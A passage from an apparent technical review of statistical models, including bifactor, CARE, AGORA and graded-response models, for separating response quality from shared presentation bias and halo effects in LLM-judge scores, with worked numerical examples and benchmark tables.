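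The way a rater uses the scale is another possible cause. Leising and colleagues distinguish liking from formal response styles, such as a tendency to agree with any description. Negative items can help separate the two. If a judge also rated how error-prone an answer is, liking the answer would raise the correctness score and lower the error-proneness score, while a habit of giving high numbers would raise both.

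They also divide liking into three parts: how much a rater likes things in general, how much raters in general like this target, and how much this rater likes this target beyond what the first two parts explain. The second part is the hardest to distinguish from quality, and through it an attractive layout could raise a response's scores from every judge on a panel.

### A general factor and several specific ones

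Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford introduced the bifactor model in 1937 to separate general mental ability from narrower abilities. For judge j's score on attribute i, the equation is

X_ij = g_ij G + s_ij S_i + E_ij

The general factor G affects every score. The specific factor S_i affects only the scores for attribute i, and E_ij is the unique part. In the classical version, all the factors are uncorrelated, so the variance of a score is the sum of the variance from G, S_i and E_ij.

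Suppose correctness, helpfulness and safety each have scores from three judges. Every general loading is 0.6, every specific loading is 0.5, and each score has a variance of 1. The general factor then accounts for 36% of a score's variance, the specific factor for 25% and the unique part for 39%. Two scores for the same attribute correlate at 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and two scores for different attributes at 0.36.

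Two indices summarise how much the general factor dominates. Omega hierarchical is its share of the variance in the sum of all the scores. Each factor's contribution to that variance is the square of its summed loadings:

General: (9 × 0.6)² = 29.16

Specific: 3 × (3 × 0.5)² = 6.75

Unique: 9 × 0.39 = 3.51

Omega hierarchical = 29.16 / 39.42 = 0.74

Explained common variance leaves out the unique parts and compares the squared loadings of individual scores:

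ECV = (9 × 0.36) / (9 × 0.36 + 9 × 0.25) = 3.24 / 5.49 = 0.59

The first index is higher because adding scores reinforces what they share. With ten attributes instead of three and the same loadings, omega hierarchical would be 0.90, while the explained common variance would still be 0.59. Psychologists usually welcome a high omega hierarchical because it suggests that a total score measures mostly one thing. This helps a developer only if that one thing is quality. If the general factor is a preference for polish, adding criteria to the rubric and summing their scores makes the total a purer measure of polish.

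### Why one score per attribute is too few

Many evaluations collect a single score for each attribute from a single judge. Each specific factor then affects only one score, so a researcher can't separate it from error. In the example, the 25% and the 39% would merge into a single 64% remainder. The researcher could still estimate the general loadings from the three correlations, but couldn't tell whether the judge had a consistent view of safety apart from its general opinion.

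The factor analysis of GPT-4o's judgments extracts three factors, which Feuer and colleagues call quality, accuracy and brevity, from five scores, too few to determine the 15 loadings uniquely. Fixing the rotation, which is the arbitrary choice of axes, removes three unknowns and leaves 12, but five scores have only 10 correlations. Infinitely many sets of loadings therefore reproduce the correlations equally well, and the three names describe only one of those sets.

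Two scores per attribute are enough to estimate its specific factor if the researcher assumes that both load equally on it. With three, the researcher can estimate each loading separately. The extra scores could come from repeated runs of one judge, but each specific factor would then include that judge's own interpretation of the attribute.

### Quality, presentation or halo

At least three explanations of the general factor in the worked example predict exactly the same correlations, 0.61 and 0.36. In the first, the judges have no bias, and the true attributes correlate at 0.36 / 0.61 = 0.59 because good responses tend to be good in several ways. In the second, the attributes are unrelated, but every judge likes polish, which has a loading of 0.6 on every score. In the third, real overlap between the attributes contributes 0.20 of the 0.36, and polish contributes the other 0.16. Fit indices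 can't distinguish between these explanations, however many responses the judges score.

The separate scores may be correlated because one quality directly affects another, rather than because they share a common cause. For example, a factual error in a medical answer can make it less helpful and less safe. Van Bork (2017) argues that researchers studying mental disorders should not expect to settle on one of several very similar factor models, and that the true model may not be a factor model.

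Whether the general factor includes a judge's own overall impression depends on who supplies the scores:

| Source of the three scores per attribute | Where one judge's own impression goes |
|---|---|
| One judge, run three times | The general factor |
| Three judges, each scoring all three attributes | Partly the general factor, partly misfit |
| Nine judges, each giving one score | The unique parts |

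The second design is the most natural, but it can mislead. Suppose 16 of the 39 percentage points in the unique part come from each judge's own impression of the response. Scores for different attributes then correlate at 0.52 when they come from the same judge, and still at 0.36 when they come from different judges. With three same-judge pairs for every six different-judge pairs, the average correlation is 0.41. A model without judge factors would put roughly 0.41 of the variance into the general factor, and the explained common variance would rise from 0.59 to about 0.68. In all three designs, a liking that every judge shares goes into the general factor.

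### A model that fits too easily

Researchers often choose the bifactor model because it fits better than its competitors, but better fit is weak evidence for it. The model has a high "fitting propensity", meaning that it can fit many different patterns of data. Bonifay and Cai showed in 2017 that this propensity is high even compared with models that have as many parameters. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues later fitted several models to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables, which had no real structure.

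Three bifactor models had 48 parameters each, but the one with three specific factors met the study's threshold for fit on 42% of the matrices, compared with 35% for the one with four and 30% for the one with five. When there are fewer specific factors, each covers more variables and can account for more of the correlations that the general factor doesn't explain. In a second comparison, a bifactor model fitted 6.8% of the matrices that an exploratory model with the same number of parameters did not fit, even though exploratory models are designed to find whatever pattern is in the data.

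The threshold was very loose, equivalent by the usual formula to an RMSEA of about 0.30. Many researchers want RMSEA, a common index of misfit, to be below about 0.08. The random matrices also included many negative correlations, which are less common among scores from judges. The percentages therefore don't show how often a bifactor model would fit meaningless judge data by conventional standards. Researchers also disagree about the size of the problem. Bader and Moshagen concluded in 2022, from three million random matrices, that the number of free parameters explains nearly all the differences in models' propensity to fit. If so, ordinary fit indices already correct for this propensity. Bonifay and colleagues reply that those comparisons did not hold the number of parameters constant.

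Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, guarded against this flexibility in an analysis of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. Their data are right and wrong answers, but the method would transfer to ratings. They compared the statistical models' fit with their ability to predict held-out answers, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

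| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC for held-out answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate factors, no general factor | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The best-fitting structure was among the worst at prediction. The ordinary bifactor model fit and predicted well, but a model with completely separate factors predicted just as well, so prediction doesn't establish that there is a general factor either. Hardy and colleagues also refitted each model after randomly reassigning questions to benchmarks. One could check judges the same way by shuffling which scores belong to correctness, helpfulness and safety. If the fit barely worsened, the specific factors would have little to do with those attributes.

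*Recommendations for Adjudicating Among Alternative Structural Models of Psychopathology* (Waldman, 2023) compares rival models by both fit and factor reliability. Reliability indices such as omega hierarchical can reveal a specific factor too weak to interpret, but they can't show what the general factor represents, because omega hierarchical is 0.74 under all three accounts of the worked example.

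### Vanishing factors and the choice of a reference

Bifactor models often give strange estimates even when they fit well. In *Anomalous Results in G-Factor Models*, Eid, Geiser and colleagues describe specific factors that vanish and loadings that follow no sensible pattern. They attribute these results to the model's assumption that the researcher samples in two stages, first drawing attributes from a larger set and then drawing targets to measure on them. The general factor is then the average score a target would get across the whole set. Developers chose correctness, helpfulness and safety because they matter, rather than drawing them at random, so an average over all attributes has no clear meaning.

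When a specific factor disappears from a bifactor model, the remaining factors change meaning. If judges' helpfulness scores reflect only their general opinion, the helpfulness factor disappears and the general factor effectively measures helpfulness. With a different set of responses, the correctness factor might disappear instead. A researcher who called the general factor "overall impression" in both analyses would be comparing different things.

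The proposed remedy is to choose the reference attribute deliberately, as Eid does with a reference method. The bifactor(S−1) model omits the specific factor for that attribute, so the general factor becomes whatever the attribute's scores have in common. With correctness as the reference in the worked example, the general factor accounts for 61% of a correctness score and 21% of a helpfulness score, down from 36%. The share of a helpfulness score due to its specific factor rises from 25% to 40%. The specific factors for helpfulness and safety now correlate at 0.37, since those attributes share something that correctness doesn't predict.

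The 21% is the part of a helpfulness score that the judges' shared view of correctness predicts. It may still reflect a shared taste for polish, because polish can affect the correctness scores that define the factor. The concern about easy fit also applies to the S−1 model, which met the loose threshold in roughly a quarter of the random matrices, about as often as a model with correlated factors.

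A variant, the bifactor S(I−1) model, uses a single measure as the reference. That measure loads only on the general factor, so a gold label is a natural choice for it.

### Anchoring the factor with known versions and labels

The obvious way to identify the general factor is to correlate it with something known, such as a gold label for correctness. This can fail for a reason that Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018), in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, proved. If all the loadings are equal to 1, the covariance of a score Y for attribute k with an outside criterion C is

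Cov(Y, C) = Cov(G, C) + Cov(S_k, C)

The data show how strongly an outside measure correlates with each score, but not how much of that correlation comes from each factor. Suppose a gold label for correctness correlates at 0.5 with each correctness score and at 0.2 with each helpfulness and safety score. The general factor could contribute 0.2 to every correlation, with the correctness factor adding 0.3 for the correctness scores. Or the general factor could contribute 0.1, with the correctness factor adding 0.4 for its own scores and the helpfulness and safety factors each adding 0.1 for theirs. Both splits produce the same correlations, so more data won't show which is right.

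Eid and colleagues analysed intelligence tests and school grades for 219 people and found that the correlations between the factors and grades depended heavily on the model's assumptions. When they assumed that the specific factors were unrelated to grades, the general factor correlated at 0.57 with mathematics grades. When they assumed that the general factor was unrelated to grades, the three specific factors correlated at 0.45 to 0.57 with them. Both models fitted very well. Letting the loadings on the general factor differ gave a unique solution, but the estimates were so imprecise that none of the correlations was significant.

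A researcher can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question: how much of the correlation between two scores comes from things that the study measured or controlled? If right and wrong answers each appear in plain and polished versions, correctness and polish are unrelated and their contributions add up. Keep the gold label's correlations of 0.5 with correctness scores and 0.2 with helpfulness scores, and suppose that polish correlates at 0.3 with both. The correlation of 0.36 between a correctness score and a helpfulness score then divides as follows:

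| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Polish | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Everything else | 0.36 − 0.19 | 0.17 |

Polish accounts for a quarter of what would have counted as the general factor in the model. The 0.09 is a causal effect of the rewrites, provided they kept the content the same. The 0.10 is harder to interpret. A wrong answer is less helpful, but a judge who spots an error may also mark the answer down more than it deserves. The remaining 0.17 could come from other good qualities of the answers, presentation features that nobody varied, or liking from some other source.

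To test for halo directly, a researcher could change one attribute and check whether a score that should be unaffected also changes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this when they showed annotators accurate but irrelevant answers. The sarcastic rewrites would allow a similar test with judges, since the rewriting model had instructions to keep the meaning. If correctness scores also fell sharply, the tone would have affected how the judge rated the facts. The published losses are for the overall score, which a judge can reasonably lower for rudeness.

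### Halo in the essay audit

The August 2026 audit of 12 judges, described earlier, also compares halo in judges and people. Sunkavalli first fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency (one of the five attributes the examination scores). The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge that overrates an essay's grammar also overrates its argument, the residuals for the two competencies correlate. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average of these correlations.

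The judges' raw scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but the residuals correlated at only 0.15 to 0.49. Most of the difference comes from the judges' agreement about each essay. The measure therefore covers only how a judge departs from the common view, and a liking for fluent prose shared by all 12 judges would not increase it.

The Portuguese essays had no separate scores from individual human raters, so the planned comparison used trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. Halo averaged 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the humans. The difference of 0.116 was only just above the preset margin of 0.10, and the two groups had rated different essays in different languages on different attributes.

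Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the English essays on the same attributes as the human raters, and estimated halo for people and judges in a single model for each set. The direction reversed:

| Essay set | Human raters, modelled alone | Human raters, modelled with the judges | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) |

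No judge now showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. But the humans' halo figures changed greatly even though their scores were the same. This is probably because the 11 judges outnumber the two humans, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A human who thinks an essay is better than the judges do will have positive residuals on every attribute, which looks like halo even if the human is right. So although the second comparison matches the essays and attributes, it may favour the judges.

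Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and adds that the check came only after the first result was known. If the original hypothesis had clearly failed, there might have been no check.

The audit also tested whether scoring each competency separately reduces halo. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each of the five competencies. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was also exploratory, but it compares the same judges on the same essays, so the difference between human and machine raters doesn't affect the comparison.

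Some of the fall in correlation may be due to random sampling, since a judge that scores high by chance in one reply can raise all five scores together. Five separate calls vary independently, which lowers the correlation without making any single score more accurate. Testing whether separate calls also improve accuracy would require comparing each competency's scores with independent human scores for that competency.

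## Can shared judge bias be separated from quality without correct answers?

Scoring each attribute in a separate call can reduce a single judge's halo effect, but it does nothing about a preference that all the judges share. Gold labels would expose such a preference, but ratings of helpfulness or clarity rarely have them, so some researchers have tried to find the shared bias from the judges' scores alone. In this section, "method" means the presentation of the response, to the extent that several judges react to it in the same way.

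*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt. It models a panel's scores as the result of one latent factor for quality and one or more confounders, which are other latent factors that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It aims to give each response a combined score that tracks quality more closely than the panel's average does.

### From scores to a quality factor

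CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, inverts the matrix of covariances between judges' scores. A zero in the inverse, called the precision matrix, means that two judges' scores are unrelated once we account for the other judges' scores.

The next step splits the precision matrix Θ into two parts:

Θ = S − L

S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Its non-zero entries off the diagonal are direct links between particular judges, such as two models from one family with the same quirk. L has low rank, meaning that a few latent factors can produce all of it. Suppose three judges' scores each have a variance of 1, and one factor gives every pair a covariance of 0.61. The precision matrix then has 1.86 on the diagonal and −0.70 everywhere else. It equals S minus L, where S has 2.56 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and L has 0.70 in every cell. If two of the judges also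 shared a quirk, the cell for that pair would differ from those for the other pairs, and S could account for the difference.

With real, noisy scores, CARE chooses the S and L that minimise

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖\*)

The first term is the misfit. The second is the sum of the absolute entries in S, which pushes weak links to zero, and the third is the total size of the factors in L, which does the same to weak factors. The numbers γ and τ set the strength of these penalties. The decomposition comes from *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010). A *Discussion* (2012) of that paper notes that a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank. A confounder that affects only two judges produces such a matrix, so its effect could end up in either S or L. The usual remedy is to assume that every latent factor affects many of the scores.

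CARE then extracts the factors from L as eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of weights, one per judge. The first accounts for as much of L as a single factor can, and each later one is at right angles to those before it. This recovers the true factors only if their loadings are also at right angles, as they would be if each judge responded to just one factor. If every judge responds positively to both quality and length, the loadings can't be at right angles, because two lists of positive numbers never are. Zhao and colleagues suggest a correction that subtracts the other factors from the quality weights. In their simulation, the correction helped when the loadings overlapped and did slight harm when they didn't.

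The last step is to decide which factor represents quality. CARE picks the strongest, assuming that quality affects all the judges while confounders are weaker or affect only some of them. The combined score then weights each judge by its loading on that factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles discrete scores. It treats quality and the confounder as each either high or low, which divides the responses into four groups. It sorts the judges into three sets with no direct links between them and averages the products of three scores, one from each set. These three-way averages can contain information that covariances lack, and CARE-Tensor uses them to estimate the size of each group and the scores that judges typically give it. It must still identify which groups are high-quality, and by default it again uses the strongest direction in L. It can then calculate the probability that a response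 is in one of those groups.

### Results and baselines

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average absolute errors on six sets of scalar ratings:

| Dataset | Average of judges | Majority vote | Better of two models without confounders | CARE-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences, 0–100) | 33.66 | 31.15 | 29.07 | 27.63 |
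| FeedbackQA | 0.830 | 0.822 | 0.793 | 0.730 |
| Review-5K (conference papers) | 2.274 | 2.608 | 2.593 | 1.957 |
| Summaries | 1.394 | 1.417 | 1.362 | 1.325 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.686 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.037 | 0.923 | 0.977 | 0.694 |

CARE has the lowest error on all six datasets. Its headline gain of 26.8% is over majority vote on UltraFeedback. Majority vote is a weak baseline for a ten-point scale because it ignores how close a 7 is to an 8. The gain over averaging on the same dataset is 9%. The paper also reports average gains of 17.4% over averaging and 12.8% over majority vote, but these pool errors from different scales, so ASSET's 100-point scale dominates them. The mean of the six percentage gains is about 15% over averaging and 18% over majority vote.

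These results depend partly on labels. The factor extraction uses none, but Zhao and colleagues chose the penalties that performed best on 15% of each dataset, which they had set aside for this purpose. The UltraFeedback ratings also come partly from GPT-4, so they may contain some of the judges' biases.

On verdicts and preferences, the results depend on the version of CARE:

| Dataset | Average of judges | Best baseline | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
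|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.0% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 72.6% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 71.7% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 63.4% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

One of the two CARE versions was the most accurate method on five of the six sets. On the sixth, the PKU safety preferences, the best method was MACE, a 2013 model that estimates how far to trust each annotator. CARE-SVD did worse than plain averaging on three sets, and on the Stanford preferences it did worse than every baseline. Someone without labels would have no obvious way to choose between the versions.

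To interpret the confounders, Zhao and colleagues correlated them with features of the text. On Review-5K, the first confounder correlated with length at about 0.49 and the second at −0.46. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, so the two are about equally related to length. On the PKU safety set, the correlation was only 0.12. As with regression on measured features, a correlation with length can't show whether the judges favored length itself or the content that the extra words added. The published analysis also doesn't report the quality factor's correlation with length. If that correlation is also high, CARE may have removed only part of the length effect.

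A more direct test used answers to which GPT-4 had added either emojis and decorative formatting or a fake citation, while keeping the meaning. The combined score should not change. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average absolute change was:

| Added feature | Majority vote | Average of judges | CARE-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis and formatting | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.375 |
| Fake citation | 0.824 | 0.325 | 0.233 |

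CARE reduced the change by 26% and 28% compared with averaging, so most of it remained. The test measures stability but not sensitivity.

### When the scores fit either explanation

Suppose quality and verbosity are unrelated across responses, and every judge has a loading of 0.5 on quality and 0.6 on verbosity. Any two judges then have a covariance of 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. A single factor with a loading of √0.61 = 0.78 fits these covariances exactly, and so do very different accounts of the judges:

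| Account | Loading on quality | Loading on verbosity | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges respond to both | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Judges respond only to quality | 0.78 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Judges respond only to verbosity | 0 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

More responses or more judges of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.61 more precise. CARE-SVD would find one factor and label it quality, much as a researcher might misread the general factor in a bifactor model. If the first account is true, that factor correlates with quality at 0.5 / 0.78 = 0.64 and with verbosity at 0.77. The judges don't need identical loadings. One factor still fits perfectly if some judges are half as sensitive as the others to both quality and verbosity.

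Data that fall into clearly separate groups can help somewhat. If quality and verbosity are each either high or low, the responses may form four visible groups, which would show that there are two factors with effects of 0.5 and 0.6. But the scores do not show that the smaller effect is quality, and a rule that takes the strongest direction would choose verbosity. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues in which the confounder dominated the covariances, CARE-SVD fell to chance while CARE-Tensor remained accurate. However, the researchers gave CARE-Tensor the correct grouping of judges and a small labelled sample to show which groups had high quality.

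Zhao and colleagues tested whether the strongest shared factor is quality by treating each recovered factor in turn as quality. The strongest one gave the lowest error on all four datasets that had more than one factor. On UltraFeedback, for example, its error was 0.622 and the next best was 0.781. This is good evidence that the strongest factor is the best one available for estimating quality, but not that it is free of bias.

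*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the judges' strongest shared direction is from human opinion. Five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The paper reports angles, whose cosines are correlations. The correlation was about 0.67 (47.7°) for task quality, which has checkable requirements, and a little over 0.4 (64° to 66°) for linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. People also agreed less with each other on those two criteria, but not by enough to explain much of the difference. The rule seems safest where answers can be checked, which is also where developers can most easily get gold labels.

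### Assumptions that restore the separation

Judges with different loading patterns make the second factor detectable. Suppose three judges have the loadings above, and three others load 0.5 on quality but only 0.2 on verbosity. The covariance between two judges is then 0.61 within the first group, 0.29 within the second and 0.37 across groups. With a single factor, 0.61 × 0.29 would have to equal 0.37², but the first is 0.18 and the second is 0.14.

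Finding two factors doesn't show which combination of them is quality, and choosing the strongest direction can produce a worse score than simple averaging here. If CARE recovered L exactly, L's first eigenvector would give the judges that favor verbosity about three times the weight of the others, because they share more variance and have less error. The resulting score would correlate with quality at 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the plain average of all six judges.

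Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove a related result for Community Notes, the system X uses to decide which user-written fact-checks to display. Their model of a rating is

rating = quality of the note + reviewer's leaning × note's leaning

Suppose each rating is a note's quality plus the product of the note's leaning and the reviewer's. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1), and three reviewers have leanings of −0.5, 0 and 2. If the neutral point moves one unit to the right, the reviewers' leanings become −1.5, −1 and 1. Changing A's quality to −0.2 and B's to 1.6 then leaves every rating the same but reverses the ranking. The ratings show how the reviewers differ from each other but not which of them is neutral. Community Notes' standard fitting procedure recovers quality only if the average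 reviewer is neutral and quality is unrelated to leaning. When the bias is a taste for verbosity instead of a political leaning, a panel of judges who nearly all like long answers fails the first condition.

Fixing the neutral point therefore requires something more, such as a judge whose loadings are known in advance. Zhao and colleagues added two human raters and two simple programs, one scoring answers by length and the other by keywords, to a panel of ten models on FeedbackQA. A second factor appeared, with a loading of 0.74 for the length program, 0.60 for the smallest Gemma model and nearly zero for both human raters. The earlier analysis, without the programs, had found no usable second factor. The result is encouraging, but the confounder was easy to find because the length program responded to almost nothing except length. It is weaker evidence that the method can identify a bias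 that every model shares.

A researcher can also use a crossed design, which makes quality and verbosity unrelated. If the two groups of judges are also equally sensitive to quality, the difference between their average scores reflects only verbosity and error, and the researcher can use it to remove verbosity from the scores. Equal sensitivity is still an assumption that the scores alone can't confirm.

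Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for cases where the strongest direction may not be quality. The first is to prefer a factor that loads similarly on all the competent judges, but verbosity does that in the first example. The second is to use an anchor set, a small set of responses with human ratings. If those ratings are gold labels, each judge in the example correlates with them at 0.5, so quality accounts for 0.25 of the 0.61 and shared bias for the other 0.36. With 100 labelled responses, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.34 to 0.63, so quality could account for anything from 0.11 to 0.40.

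Ordinary human ratings can contain the same bias. Sunkavalli derives a formula for the quality variance that allows for this if there are two sets of anchors:

quality variance = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

K is the covariance between two judges, P is the covariance between the two anchor sets, and M₁ and M₂ are the covariances of the judges with each set. Suppose both anchor sets reflect quality as strongly as the judges do, but the first contains a quarter as much of the shared bias and the second contains half as much. Then K is 0.61, P is 0.295, M₁ is 0.34 and M₂ is 0.43, and the formula correctly gives 0.25 as the part of K due to quality. The formula fails when either set is as biased as the judges, because the denominator is then zero. It also requires all the judges to have the same loadings, and neither of the real panels that Sunkavalli tested met that condition.

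Even a perfect estimate of the size of the bias may not improve the scores. If every judge loads 0.5 on quality and 0.6 on verbosity, any weighted sum of their scores contains quality and verbosity in the same proportions. The anchors show how much of the shared variance is bias, but not which responses benefited from it. Correcting those scores would require a judge with a different loading pattern or a separate measure of verbosity.

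### Treating agreement as reliability

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, makes the assumption that CARE tries to avoid, which is that judges' errors are independent once we know the quality of the response. For each judge, AGORA estimates the probability of a rating of at least k as

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α × quality − β_k)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The thresholds β describe how leniently the judge uses the scale, and α is its reliability, or how sharply its ratings rise with quality. AGORA alternates between estimating the quality of each response and estimating α and β for each judge, and then gives more weight to judges with a higher α. It also lets ratings of related attributes inform one another.

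Ahn compared the methods on 100 random panels of five judges. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings:

| Benchmark | Responses | Average of judges | CARE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 50 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.545 |
| | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.559 | 0.568 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 50 | 0.715 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
| | 360 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.729 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 50 | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
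| | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

CARE's advantage over averaging is much smaller here than in the CARE paper, and it disappears with 50 responses. Five judges provide only ten covariances, which is very few for separating several factors. Rank correlations also don't capture uniform shifts in scores, which the absolute errors in the CARE paper include.

AGORA's better results don't mean that it removes shared bias. In the example with loadings of 0.5 and 0.6, the "quality" it estimates would be the same mixture of quality and verbosity. Suppose one judge on a large panel of this kind loads 0.5 on quality and 0 on verbosity. Its covariance with each of the others is 0.25, so a one-factor model gives it a loading of 0.25 / 0.78 = 0.32, compared with 0.78 for the rest. It would get less weight because it doesn't share their bias, even though its loading on quality is the same as theirs.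 Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias common to all the judges.

Ahn checked panels with two models from the same family and found that AGORA beat the average in 96% of them. But the average contains the shared bias too, so beating it doesn't show that the dependence is harmless.

Assuming that judges are independent also makes a model overconfident in their combined verdict. If ten judges are each right 70% of the time and always agree, their shared verdict is also right 70% of the time, but a model that assumes independence gives it a 99.98% probability of being right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between pairs of judges, which gives less weight to redundant agreement.

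Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of preference pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Frontier judges' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight judges, so a mixed panel comes closer to what AGORA assumes. But a mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of the three frontier judges.

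## Do LLM evaluation data meet these models' assumptions, and what study design would help?

Most of these models assume that content and presentation are unrelated, that their effects add up, that scores are continuous, that observations are independent, and that the judges represent some larger population. LLM evaluation data often violate all five. A different statistical model can fix some of these violations, but others require different data. In this section, "method" mostly means the presentation of the response. It means the rater when we discuss severity or panels of judges, and the judge's overall impression when we discuss several scores from one call.

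### Better answers often look better

Bifactor models assume that content and presentation are uncorrelated, and many length corrections implicitly do the same. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added a term for elaborate wording or length to the Bradley-Terry model and counted how many of the best responses it ranked at the top. In one test, they built answers from true and false statements and made the wording elaborate regardless of quality. Using Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, the model identified 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. On SummEval, where longer summaries also get higher human scores and the assumption is therefore wrong, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

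In their simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the presentation feature reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Such correlations seem to be common. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found much larger effects of length on several reward models from comparing long and short responses in existing datasets than from rewriting the same responses to be longer or shorter. Other differences between the responses therefore accounted for much of the apparent length bias.

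A crossed design removes the correlation. Where that is impossible, Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 40 labelled comparisons, this rule applied the correction in 59% of the cases where it was appropriate and in none where it was not. With five comparisons, it applied the correction in only 22% of the appropriate cases and made two mistakes in 6,000 decisions.

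### Adding effects on a scale with a ceiling

If effects are additive, polish adds as much to the rating of a wrong answer as to that of a right one. The evidence on this is mixed. Assertive wording made annotators miss errors, and a narrative style increased safety judges' misses of harmful content more than it reduced their false alarms. But the large survey of chatbot users detected no difference between the effects of confidence cues on right and wrong answers.

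A rater's severity isn't constant either. Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one human rater's scores and measured the judges' severity against a second human rater's scores, so that errors in the first rater's scores could not create a pattern. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

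The obvious remedy is to include the interactions in the model, but an interaction can also come from the scale itself. Suppose a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, and the probability of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(opinion − β_k)

The thresholds β for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2, −1, 0 and 1. The judge's opinion is 3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and polish raises either opinion by exactly 1. The average scores are then:

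| | Plain | Polished | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4.81 | 4.93 | 0.12 |
| Wrong answer | 2.62 | 3.38 | 0.76 |

Polish appears to help wrong answers more than six times as much as right ones, although it changes the judge's opinion of both equally. The right answer is already near the top of the scale and has little room to gain. The interaction between polish and correctness matters to a developer who trains a model on the raw scores, but it isn't evidence that polish sways the judge more when the answer is wrong.

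### Models for ordered scores

The calculation above uses a simple form of the graded-response model, which Samejima published in 1969. The full version is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

where θ is the quality of the response and α, as in AGORA, is how sharply the scores rise with quality. Like the cutpoints in *Skewed Score*, the thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies this model to seven judges. Each judge scored the same responses under four wordings of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each wording has its own α and thresholds, but θ stays the same. Reliability ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 for the relevance of summaries, scored on a five-point scale, but only from 0.34 to 0.53 for the understandability of dialogue, which had two possible scores. Expanding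 the scale for naturalness from three points to five raised the range of reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. Seven points brought no consistent further gain.

The quality estimates behind these figures include the judge's consistent preferences in presentation. The paper suggests a later extension that would examine verbosity using differential item functioning, which tests whether responses of equal quality get different scores because of some other feature. That test needs responses known to be equal in quality.

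A many-facet Rasch model has separate terms for the rater and the attribute. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted this version to SummEval:

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

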